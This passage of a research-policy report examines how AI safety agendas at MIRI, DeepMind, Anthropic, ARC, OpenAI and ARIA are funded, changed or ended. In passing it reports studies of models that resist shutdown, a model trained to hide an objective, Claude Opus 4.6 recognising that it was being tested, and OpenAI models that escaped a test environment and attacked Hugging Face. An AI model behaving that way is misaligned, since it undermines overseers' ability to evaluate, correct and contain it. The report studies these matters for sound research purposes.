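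- endogenous steering resistance, a model's tendency to recover when researchers push its internal activity off course
- self-interpretation adapters, small additions that help a model describe its own internal activity.

UK AISI, Anthropic, the Amaranth Foundation and others fund the foundation's work, and it collaborates with researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This weakens the rivalry claim, because Anthropic has a large interpretability programme and still funds projects that the foundation promotes as neglected. The funding shows that these funders find the work promising, but not that self-other overlap makes a model safer.

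Some of the portfolio is also not especially neglected. Arb Research places gradient routing within research on removing dangerous capabilities from models, an agenda with an estimated 10 to 50 full-time staff and support from Coefficient Giving, UK AISI and AI companies. None of the four projects needs a brain-computer interface, and researchers can test all of them on existing models. Wentworth's selection argument predicts this pattern, where bets that produce results quickly attract outside money and stranger ones don't. AE Studio turned to alignment because it had come to expect powerful AI sooner, so it may have had good reason to favour the quicker bets.

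### Two reviews of the field

Arb Research's 2025 review is mainly a catalogue of who works on what. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and say they aren't specialists in most of the subjects. They tried to include early work that is hard to describe, but admit they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems that somebody could already write a paper about. An agenda could therefore be missing from the review because it is neglected.

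The staffing estimates still suggest a possible gap. The 500 or more people who train commercial models to behave well are doing what the review calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model based on its outputs. According to the review, the case for this work depends on many assumptions, including that models learn roughly human concepts and will find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt. Far fewer people work on research for a world in which those assumptions fail. Control, for example, had 11 people in the September 2025 headcount.

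For the other review, Rethink Priorities wanted to find neglected work across AI safety and governance, but Dickens narrowed the search to policy advocacy and the effects of AI on animals. Dickens set technical research aside because it had more money, other people knew it better, and several funders were already looking for neglected technical ideas. Dickens concedes that some technical subfields may be underfunded, but doesn't try to name them.

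Two of the four top recommendations in Dickens's study are talking to policymakers about extinction risk and drafting legislation. In support, Dickens cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates. The study's summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, includes what it describes as a quick estimate that funding for implementation is below 10% of funding for research. Dickens spent three months on the study and had no background in policy.

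The case for work on animals is that even if there is an 80% chance that an AI aligned with human values would treat animals well, a 20% chance of a bad outcome remains, while the subject receives less than 5% of AI safety resources. Comparing these percentages leaves out tractability, so it doesn't show how much the next dollar would achieve.

The summary also says that much current safety work is most useful if transformative AI is more than 15 years away, and cites forecasts that give a 25–75% chance that it arrives within five to ten years. This is a reason to favour quick projects over agent foundations. A funder who accepted this reasoning could agree with Wentworth about which problems are hardest and still fund other work.

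### Where the judges agree

The table compares these recommendations with Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, which also ranked areas of technical research.

| Judge | Where more resources should go | View of conceptual theory |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues | Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, interactions between AI agents | Middling importance, low tractability |
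| Open Philanthropy | Eight starred areas, including tests of collusion and realistic uses of interpretability | Proposals must meet a high bar |
| Wentworth | The hardest conceptual problems | The main priority |
| AE Studio | Methods from neuroscience, provably safe architectures | Some interest, through provable safety |
| Dickens | Policy advocacy, AI and animals | Not assessed |

Survey respondents and Open Philanthropy agreed most closely about interpretability. Respondents ranked validating and applying interpretability methods 13th, and analysing features and circuits 60th. At about the same time, Open Philanthropy starred only the use of interpretability on realistic tasks. This agreement supports changing what interpretability researchers do, which a funder could achieve without cutting the agenda's funding. Respondents and Open Philanthropy also both valued research on collusion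 between AI systems, which ranked 17th in the survey.

The judges do not similarly agree on a neglected agenda. Wentworth's favourite ranked low in the survey, and Open Philanthropy approached it cautiously. Most of AE Studio's ideas are not among the survey's 105 areas, and respondents suggested another 16 research directions that the list had missed. The judges also tend to recommend work close to what they know. AE Studio has neuroscientists, Wentworth does theoretical research, and O'Brien and colleagues recruited people who had published in the areas they rated.

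Averages can hide a minority who strongly support an idea. Provably safe architectures, which AE Studio also favours, finished 45th in the survey, but experts disagreed about them more than about any other area. Their tractability ratings varied so much that at least one expert must have given them a 1 and another a 5. That makes the area a good candidate for regranting or the S-process. Embedded agency and decision theory were not among the ten areas with the most disagreement, so the survey gives less reason to think that their averages hide an enthusiastic minority.

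The tractability ratings are also predictions that later events can test. Resolution's grant for theory-led research is 16 times the $10 million in the survey's question. If the grant produces significant, measurable advances by 2028, the experts will have been too pessimistic about theory, at least at that level of funding.

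## How research agendas have persisted, changed or ended

Nobody will know for years whether Resolution's grant was a good bet, but several older alignment agendas have already disappointed the people who ran them. If the persistence claim is right, we would expect those people to have continued long after the discouraging evidence arrived. The table gives approximate dates for six agendas, who decided what happened to each, and where the people and money went.

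| Agenda | Discouraging evidence | Change | Who decided | People and money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's software-based research | December 2019 | Dropped as the main focus, December 2020 | The leaders who had started it | Some staff left, but the budget stayed about the same |
| MIRI's agent foundations team | By late 2021 | Left MIRI, June 2024 | The same leaders | Researchers became independent; MIRI turned to policy |
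| Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind | Winter 2024–25 | Cut back, March 2025 | The team itself | Stayed in interpretability |
| Interpretability at Anthropic | 2025 | New methods, same programme | Anthropic | Stayed in interpretability |
| Eliciting latent knowledge at ARC | Early 2022 | New approach, November 2022 | ARC's researchers | Stayed at ARC |
| Reward modelling | Nothing that stopped it | Became standard practice after 2021 | Nobody in particular | Moved to AI companies' product teams |

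### MIRI's two theoretical agendas

MIRI has changed direction several times. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that its founders set out in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. By about 2003 they had dropped that assumption and turned to alignment. MIRI focused mainly on agent foundations from 2013, then on a second agenda, which relied on writing software, from 2017 to 2020.

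Nate Soares's *2018 Update* (2018) explained MIRI's second agenda, which sought a foundation for optimisation that people could understand from the start. Modern AI systems instead learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors and produces a system that nobody designed in detail. Soares's colleague Benya Fallenstein had begun the earliest version of the agenda about three years before. MIRI's researchers wrote programs to test their intuitions, and Soares thought good engineers from many backgrounds could now contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. "None of us expect this research to die soon," he wrote.

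MIRI kept the technical details secret. Soares also acknowledged that people had to judge progress mostly by abstract argument, because the programs could not yet do anything impressive. As a result, only insiders could discover that the agenda was failing.

MIRI recognised fairly quickly that the project was falling short. In December 2019 it reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself. He and several others still thought the theory might be sound, but MIRI's leaders reasoned that trying to rescue the project would take time away from looking for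 a better plan. According to the crowding-out argument, nobody has the job of weighing those two options. Soares and Yudkowsky made this decision even though they had helped to start the agenda, which should have made them more prone than anyone to escalation of commitment.

When the agenda lost its place at MIRI, hardly any money became available to anyone else. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and expected to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, although it had no settled research plan. Open Philanthropy alone had given it $4.38 million that year. Some staff left, others tried to save the project, and the rest looked for new ideas.

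Agent foundations, which had continued alongside the software work, lasted longer. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. MIRI's leaders were discouraged mainly by the shortage of time. Yudkowsky described the situation in late 2021 as "incredibly grim". When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, was nine years away. On that forecast, a theory that needed ten more years would probably arrive too late.

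MIRI then made policy and public communication its priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) still promised support for technical research programmes, but the agent foundations team left at the end of June. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding before they decided to part ways.

A reader of the announcement pointed out that MIRI wanted governments to halt the development of advanced AI, and that a halt is worth much more if somebody uses the extra time to solve alignment. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership had too little hope in this agenda to keep supporting it, although the employee thought the world was better off with it. There had also been dissent inside MIRI about the wider change of strategy. One staff member argued that research was what MIRI did best, and that theoretical work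 on agents could help regulators set safety standards.

The researchers did not find new funding straight away. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski reported that he had been out of work for more than a month. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on MIRI's decision and then on grant applications. He opened an account for small donations and kept studying when an AI system can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. He also thought secrecy had slowed MIRI's research by cutting it off from outside feedback.

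In 2026, Jeremy Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that Demski, Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat, all formerly at MIRI, would continue MIRI's agent foundations work at Resolution with him and Kaarel Hänni. Five people is a large team for such a small field. But Gillen expects most safety research, including the team's own, to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon, and he considers delaying it more important. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, so the work was revived with new money rather than through cuts to another programme.

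MIRI also sent people to a growing rival agenda. Bourgon writes that MIRI helped set up a shared workspace for groups such as Redwood Research, which is best known for work on control, and often encouraged applicants who did not fit MIRI's narrower needs to apply to Redwood. Large programmes may have gained some staff this way, but these were people MIRI had already decided it could not use.

### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

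When a neural network processes a word, its internal activity at each stage is a list of thousands of numbers. A single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts, so reading the numbers one by one reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list *x* as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>*n*</sub>*d*<sub>*n*</sub>

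Each *d* is a fixed pattern, each *f* measures how strongly that pattern is present, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises the error in reconstructing *x* and the total size of the *f*s, and the second penalty pushes most of the *f*s to zero. A list of 4,000 numbers might become 100 active patterns out of a possible 16,000. Researchers hoped each pattern would match one concept a person could recognise, such as a request for something harmful.

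In 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. That July it released a large set of these autoencoders for other researchers to use. In March 2025 the team stopped prioritising the technique.

The decision followed tests on a practical task, reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). They compared detectors built on a sparse autoencoder's patterns with linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each number in *x* by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The team had expected detectors built on the autoencoder's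 readable patterns to rely less on accidental clues, such as a phrase that happened to appear in many harmful training examples. But the linear probes were nearly perfect and needed less computation.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had reached a similar result in February. It tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in conditions that should have suited them, with few examples, unbalanced categories, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. The SAEs still did not consistently beat simple methods. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win" and had repeatedly been misled by promising results that disappeared when they looked for a stronger method to compare against.

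They also suspected that the field had been measuring progress badly. Newer autoencoders reconstructed their inputs more accurately, but accuracy may have been a poor measure of usefulness. If so, researchers could have reported better scores every few months without making the method more useful. An agenda can last a long time this way even if its researchers have no attachment to past spending, because the evidence they see keeps improving.

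The DeepMind team gathered the discouraging evidence itself and acted on it within months, even though it had recently built a large public resource around the technique. The two team members who co-wrote Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also helped to write the announcement. However, the team left open a return to the technique, and nobody had to give up a job in interpretability to stop working on it.

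Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers moved to more practical work. Nanda, Conmy and colleagues' *GDM Interp Progress Updates* include an advertisement for researchers in applied interpretability. Arb Research's list of the company's safety work in 2025 includes a study in which Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated whether models that resist being shut down were protecting themselves or had received ambiguous instructions. By December 2025, reverse-engineering whole networks was no longer the team's main aim. It preferred to choose a safety problem first, use whatever method worked, and check progress on a measurable task.

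Nanda has since worked on activation oracles, models that answer questions in plain language about another model's internal activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a test suite that he, Jan Bauer, Adam Karvonen and others released for them. It also reports an August 2026 finding by other researchers that oracles performed significantly worse when built from the suspect model itself than when built from a safe version of it, which an auditor may not have. Researchers identified this weakness while the method was still new, before a large programme had formed around it.

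### Anthropic's continued investment in interpretability

Anthropic, by contrast, said it was increasing its commitment to interpretability despite 2025's disappointments. In April, a month after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers can't rule out deception or other hidden problems by watching behaviour alone, because they don't understand how their models reach decisions. He compared the aim to a brain scan for AI and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

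The two companies' positions conflict less than they appear to. A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect. It works well for recognising harmful prompts, which developers can collect by the thousand, but is less useful for discovering problems nobody has thought of, which was Anthropic's main interest.

In March 2025 it had tested this with an auditing game. One group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to work out what it was. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. However, an ordinary search of the training data by meaning also worked, so the game gave less support to sparse autoencoders than it first seemed to. Results like this also weaken the case for interpretability in general, because they show that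 it beats simpler methods on fewer tasks than its supporters had thought.

Anthropic has kept its interpretability programme but changed its methods. In 2024 it used sparse autoencoders to find millions of patterns in one of its commercial models. In 2025 it moved on to circuit tracing, which follows how such patterns influence one another as the model produces an answer. On 7 May 2026 it published natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity directly into readable text.

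Anthropic used this last method to check Claude Opus 4.6. It found signs that the model recognised it was being tested in 16–26% of benchmark transcripts, but in under 1% of transcripts from real use. This is useful because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently with customers. Amodei had hoped for unexpected findings of this kind, and this one makes the returns look better than Hendrycks and Hiscott judged them a year earlier. The percentages don't show whether a cheaper method would have revealed the same thing, and sparse autoencoders fell out of favour over that question.

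An outsider can't easily tell whether this is sensible patience or escalation of commitment. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability at Anthropic, is one of the company's founders, so ending the programme would be unusually awkward. Anthropic does not publish what the programme costs or what failures would lead the company to cut it. Amodei's target for 2027 is the closest thing to a published test, but he did not say what would follow if Anthropic missed it.

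### From hidden knowledge to formal explanations

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021, after leaving OpenAI, and its first agenda was eliciting latent knowledge. ARC's standard example is an AI system that guards a diamond. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake and tamper with the camera so that the owners see nothing wrong, even though the system has detected the theft. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report the theft to them.

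The obvious approach, rewarding correct answers to questions that people can check, could teach the system either to answer from its own information or to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both strategies score equally well on those questions and give different answers only in cases like the theft. ARC's researchers would propose a method and then look for any imaginable situation in which it failed. In early 2022 they invited outsiders to propose methods, received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, but none survived every counterexample.

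By November 2022 ARC had changed its approach. It now aimed to explain why the camera normally shows a diamond, and to raise an alarm if the camera later shows one for a different reason. This requires a definition of "explanation" precise enough for a computer to find explanations in a network far too large for people to understand. ARC called such explanations heuristic arguments. Like a proof, a heuristic argument is based on a system's structure, but it produces a best estimate instead of a certainty. It starts from the assumption that two quantities are unrelated, and the estimate is revised whenever somebody identifies a connection.

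Such an estimate could help with very rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of finding it. Researchers might be able to infer the danger from the model's structure without finding an example.

In 2024 ARC's researchers tried this on small language models. They compared methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity with importance sampling, a statistical technique that concentrates on the inputs most likely to produce the rare output. Both were better than random testing, but, as with sparse autoencoders, the simpler method, importance sampling, did better than the one the researchers hoped to develop. One early experiment on small models was weak grounds for abandoning a long theoretical project, but ARC's decision to continue also shows how much freedom theorists have to treat a bad result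 as premature.

MIRI reported that ARC's founder, Christiano, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. ARC has continued without him. Resolution describes ARC as growing and says its work has produced open problems for researchers in complexity theory, the mathematics of how hard problems are to compute. But Resolution observes that no theory-focused non-profit has yet changed how companies train their most capable models. After four years of work on heuristic arguments, there is still no evidence that would justify either stopping or expanding it.

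### How reward modelling left the safety field

It is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a formula for a good answer. Reward modelling makes use of this. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called the reward model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, such that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

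The predicted probability is 50% if the scores are equal and 73% if A's score is one point higher. Developers then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017 to contribute to safety. It later proved excellent for turning a raw language model into a helpful assistant, so companies adopted it. The independent dataset of the field's history found 25 papers on RLHF and related methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, a roughly 70-fold increase. Its count of all safety papers grew about 11-fold over the same period. Some newer methods train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, so the original technique is now partly obsolete.

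Resolution calls RLHF today's primary alignment technique. AI companies employ most of the people who apply it to commercial models, so safety funders could stop paying for it without ending the agenda. RLHF is a poor example of crowding out because the companies would not otherwise have spent those salaries on agent foundations.

The commercial success of RLHF still had a drawback for safety research. A safety team studying RLHF would ask how it might fail on systems more capable than people, while a product team has more reason to ask whether customers like the next model. Commercial success doesn't resolve the worry that RLHF only hides problems. An agenda can therefore gain far more resources while the question that started it becomes neglected.

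### Fourteen closures and changes of direction

The same dataset, which is meant to cover the whole field, lists 14 endings between 2005 and mid-2026, of which 3 were closures and 11 were changes of focus. These occurred at ten organisations, with half at MIRI, OpenAI and Coefficient Giving.

Few, if any, of the closures were due to disappointing research results. The philanthropic FTX Future Fund closed in 2022 when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 after years of friction with the University of Oxford's philosophy faculty. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team after both its leaders had left.

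The dataset's compiler concludes that research agendas seldom end outright, and more often become ordinary practice, like reward modelling, or fade into the background, like agent foundations. The histories here fit that conclusion, but the dataset's count of organisational closures and pivots is weak evidence for it. An organisation can close while its research continues elsewhere, and a team can drop a method without any change to its organisation. The count includes Coefficient Giving's change of name and structure in 2025 as a pivot. But it dates MIRI's pivots to 2013, 2018 and 2024, omitting Soares's announcement in December 2020 that MIRI's main research project had largely failed.

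The evidence that faded agendas are still active is also weak. The dataset treats an agenda as active if new papers contain certain phrases, but a phrase can stay in use after the research programme it came from has ended. Eight of the 14 events fall between 2024 and mid-2026, a period that the compiler searched much more thoroughly than earlier years. Resolution now has a new team working on agent foundations, which the dataset lists as faded.

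The most serious gap in the evidence concerns groups that stop work without announcing it. If a researcher quietly drops an idea and applies for a different grant, there is no event to record. Arb Research tries to track unsuccessful work, but it relies on public information.

### Is the persistence claim true?

Most of the agendas that people publicly abandoned changed quickly. DeepMind's team took a few months, and ARC and MIRI's software project took about a year. Agent foundations lasted at least two and a half years after MIRI's leaders became deeply pessimistic, but the delay is hard to call irrational because they had no better plan for most of that time. No outsider had to force any of these decisions on people who refused to see the evidence.

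These cases are a biased sample, though. Suppose 30 agendas run into trouble. Researchers change ten within a year and publish their reasons, drop ten without telling anyone, and continue the other ten. Anyone who collects published explanations will find only the first ten and conclude that researchers respond promptly to bad news. A list of agendas can instead make researchers seem more persistent than they are, because the ten they dropped may still look active.

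The persistence claim also concerns large programmes, and only the two interpretability programmes here are clearly large. The case of sparse autoencoders shows that such a programme can abandon a favoured method after investing heavily in it, but not that a company would close the programme itself. As long as researchers can replace one method with another, no single result would count as a failure of interpretability as a whole. Continuing to replace methods is reasonable if researchers learn something from each one that improves the next. It would be harder to defend if every method looked promising at first but then compared poorly with a linear probe.

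Resolution's founders think that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that researchers who join a company to try something different find it hard to resist more urgent work. A company that releases a model every few months always needs another evaluation or safeguard. If they are right, established safety teams keep their staff because of upcoming deadlines rather than sunk costs, and requiring managers to ignore past spending would change very little.

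Small organisations built around one idea may persist longest. DeepMind's researchers kept their jobs and colleagues when they gave up on sparse autoencoders, whereas ARC would have to find another purpose or close if it gave up on heuristic arguments. CORAL, which had two people in the 2025 headcount, still works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent can reason when none of its hypotheses is exactly true. Its leader, Vanessa Kosoy, was already developing the theory with MIRI's support in 2020. That may be admirable patience, but a two-person group has nobody to spare for an independent check. Studies of drug companies with a single project give a better idea than CORAL does of how depending on one idea affects decisions.

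MIRI was also small and committed to an unusual view of AI, yet it dropped two agendas. It could do so partly because its donors supported the organisation as a whole. Bourgon also wanted MIRI's identity to rest on as few beliefs as possible, so that it could discard one that turned out to be wrong. Resolution might have similar freedom because several research directors run their own areas within it. It could close one area and move the staff to another, which a group with only one agenda can't do.

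When agendas changed, neglected research gained little. MIRI turned to policy, DeepMind's team stayed in interpretability, and ARC kept its people working on theory, but on a different problem. Because none of them passed its savings to a small agenda elsewhere, the share *s* in the earlier condition for moving a dollar, which is the share that reaches neglected work, was close to zero. A funder who wanted to support such work would have had to pay for it separately.

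## The record of large announced programmes

Some large programmes began with a public promise about resources, which could tie up money or computing power for years if the organisation kept it. OpenAI made the best-known of these promises in July 2023. MIRI, ARC and Google DeepMind's interpretability team could all change course without breaking any such promise.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, who already ran the company's alignment research. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. To check this system, the team would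 search for bad behaviour and suspicious internal activity, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests detected them. The plan combined scalable oversight, interpretability and evaluations, so one team was taking on several of the field's largest agendas.

OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, that nobody told the team how to count the 20%. One source said it could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years with most of the total in the fourth. Outsiders often ignored the words "secured to date". For example, members of the US Senate (2024) asked OpenAI in a letter whether it would honour its commitment of 20% "of its computing resources".

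The choice of reading makes a large difference when a company is growing quickly. If the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year, and its total then doubled every year, it would have 1,500 units over the four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Units in first year | Units over four years | Share of all computing power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% of everything OpenAI has each year | 20 | 300 | 20% |
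| 20% of the July 2023 amount each year | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount each year | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 2% of the July 2023 amount for three years, then 14% | 2 | 20 | 1.3% |

The problem would receive 15 times as much under the most generous reading as under the least generous. OpenAI also expected "many teams to contribute", so the new team never had a clear claim to the whole amount.

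### Refused requests and closure

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Its computing power came from OpenAI's ordinary budget, which managers revised every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra chips, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team still published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. But one source said the shortage of chips held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

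Five of Kahn's sources thought the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage dated from the team's first days. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike made a similar complaint publicly when he resigned in May 2024: "Sometimes we were struggling for compute". Sutskever had left two days earlier. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team, less than 11 months into its four-year programme, and giving them other jobs in the company.

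Later accounts often say that the team received 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. That figure comes from a 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" Kahn's 2024 article mentions the same percentages, but only as one way to read the pledge. The reporters discussed their investigation on a Lawfare podcast, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026). A summary of the investigation in the newsletter Tech Brew adds that the team's chips were OpenAI's oldest. It does not specify whether the 1–2% is a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023 or of the larger amount it had later.

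If the pledge is read as allowing OpenAI to supply most of the computing power in the fourth year, 1–2% in the first year would not break it, since OpenAI would have until July 2027 to supply the rest. That is a weak defence, because a team can't plan ambitious experiments around chips that may arrive three years later.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that the company needed to keep strengthening its safety work to match each new model. They wanted rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop", an approach that put more weight on models under development than on theories about future ones. OpenAI also said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation so they would not work in isolation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, takes that argument seriously but thinks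 critics have good reason to doubt that the new structure will give safety enough priority.

In August 2024 Altman restated the pledge, in a post quoted by Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, as 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company". This is much easier to meet than a pledge limited to superintelligence research, because it can include protecting current products. By August 2026, for example, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If that activity used half of the company's computing power, monitoring would use 10% of the total, before counting any alignment research. OpenAI could show how much of the pledge it has delivered by publishing how much computing power each safety project has used since July 2023.

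### Where the Superalignment researchers came from and went

The announcement drew few people from other organisations at first. Leike said most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and others came from elsewhere in the company. Much of the new programme was therefore an existing one with a new name and a larger promise. OpenAI aimed its recruitment at successful machine-learning researchers who had never worked on alignment. Those who joined added to the field, though a start-up or university working on alignment might have recruited some of them instead.

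This large programme also sent some money to smaller groups. In December 2023 OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, announced $10 million in grants for academics, non-profits and other outside researchers working on the same problem, though Schmidt might have given his share to AI safety anyway.

After the closure, some researchers continued similar projects in other OpenAI teams, while others left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the number of people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to 16 within months. His estimate covered more than one team. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman went to Anthropic, and Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence.

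These moves give little support to the rivalry claim. The best-known people who left went to another large programme or to a new company with plenty of investors. The computing power stayed at OpenAI, where Leike thought safety had lost out to "shiny products". This looks more like Gan's model, in which safety competes with customers and capability research, than like a contest between research agendas.

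### Mission Alignment and Preparedness

OpenAI's similarly named Mission Alignment team was, by the company's description, a support unit that explained its mission to staff and the public, according to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*. Altman announced the team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam in charge. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported early in 2026 that the company had closed it and transferred its seven employees. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* reports that the company called this a routine reorganisation and said the staff would do similar work elsewhere. Achiam became chief futurist and later left. If OpenAI's description of the team is right, the closure took almost nothing from technical research and, despite the team's name, was not the loss of another alignment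 programme.

The Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them, mattered more. In July 2026 the company put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second such merger in less than two years. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over as interim head.

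In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Brockman as saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

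OpenAI rejected the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The company said it had leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that can improve itself, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now have these responsibilities. They disagree about whether what remains is still a team, which an outsider can't settle from an organisation chart. Constantin's original article raised the more practical concern that no single team could now see all the risks together.

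The work clearly continued. On the day of the denial, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind until it had more evidence that the safeguards worked. OpenAI said stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

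OpenAI's Superalignment team could not get extra chips, yet a safety rule later delayed the company's most important training. Urgency probably explains much of this difference. Managers find it harder to ignore a model that has already broken out of a test environment than a superintelligence that nobody has built. They can also postpone a research project more easily than they can release a model that their own published rules have flagged. Work tied to the next model can therefore keep its resources even when the company repeatedly reorganises the people who do it.

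Relations between OpenAI and some of its safety staff remained poor. In October the company fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to let powerful AI act in systems such as electricity grids only through a "gatekeeper" that required mathematical guarantees. These guarantees require a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe, such as a limit on how much more likely a blackout could be than if the AI did nothing.

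The gatekeeper also needs a certificate that the AI's controller meets the specification. One kind of certificate is a function that assigns a number to every possible state of the grid. The number is zero or less at the start and above zero in every blackout, and nothing that can happen under the controller raises it, so the modelled grid can never reach a blackout. Finding such a function may take a powerful AI system, but a small, trusted program can check it with much less computation. The guarantee's reliability for the real grid depends on how accurate the model is.

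Safeguarded AI is a large announced programme for the kind of agenda that most divided O'Brien and colleagues' experts, which counts against treating large programmes and unpopular agendas as opposites. Its contractors include people who might never have worked on AI safety otherwise. HASH, a start-up, leads a team that has interviewed more than 80 people in the drug supply chain and built mathematical models of their work.

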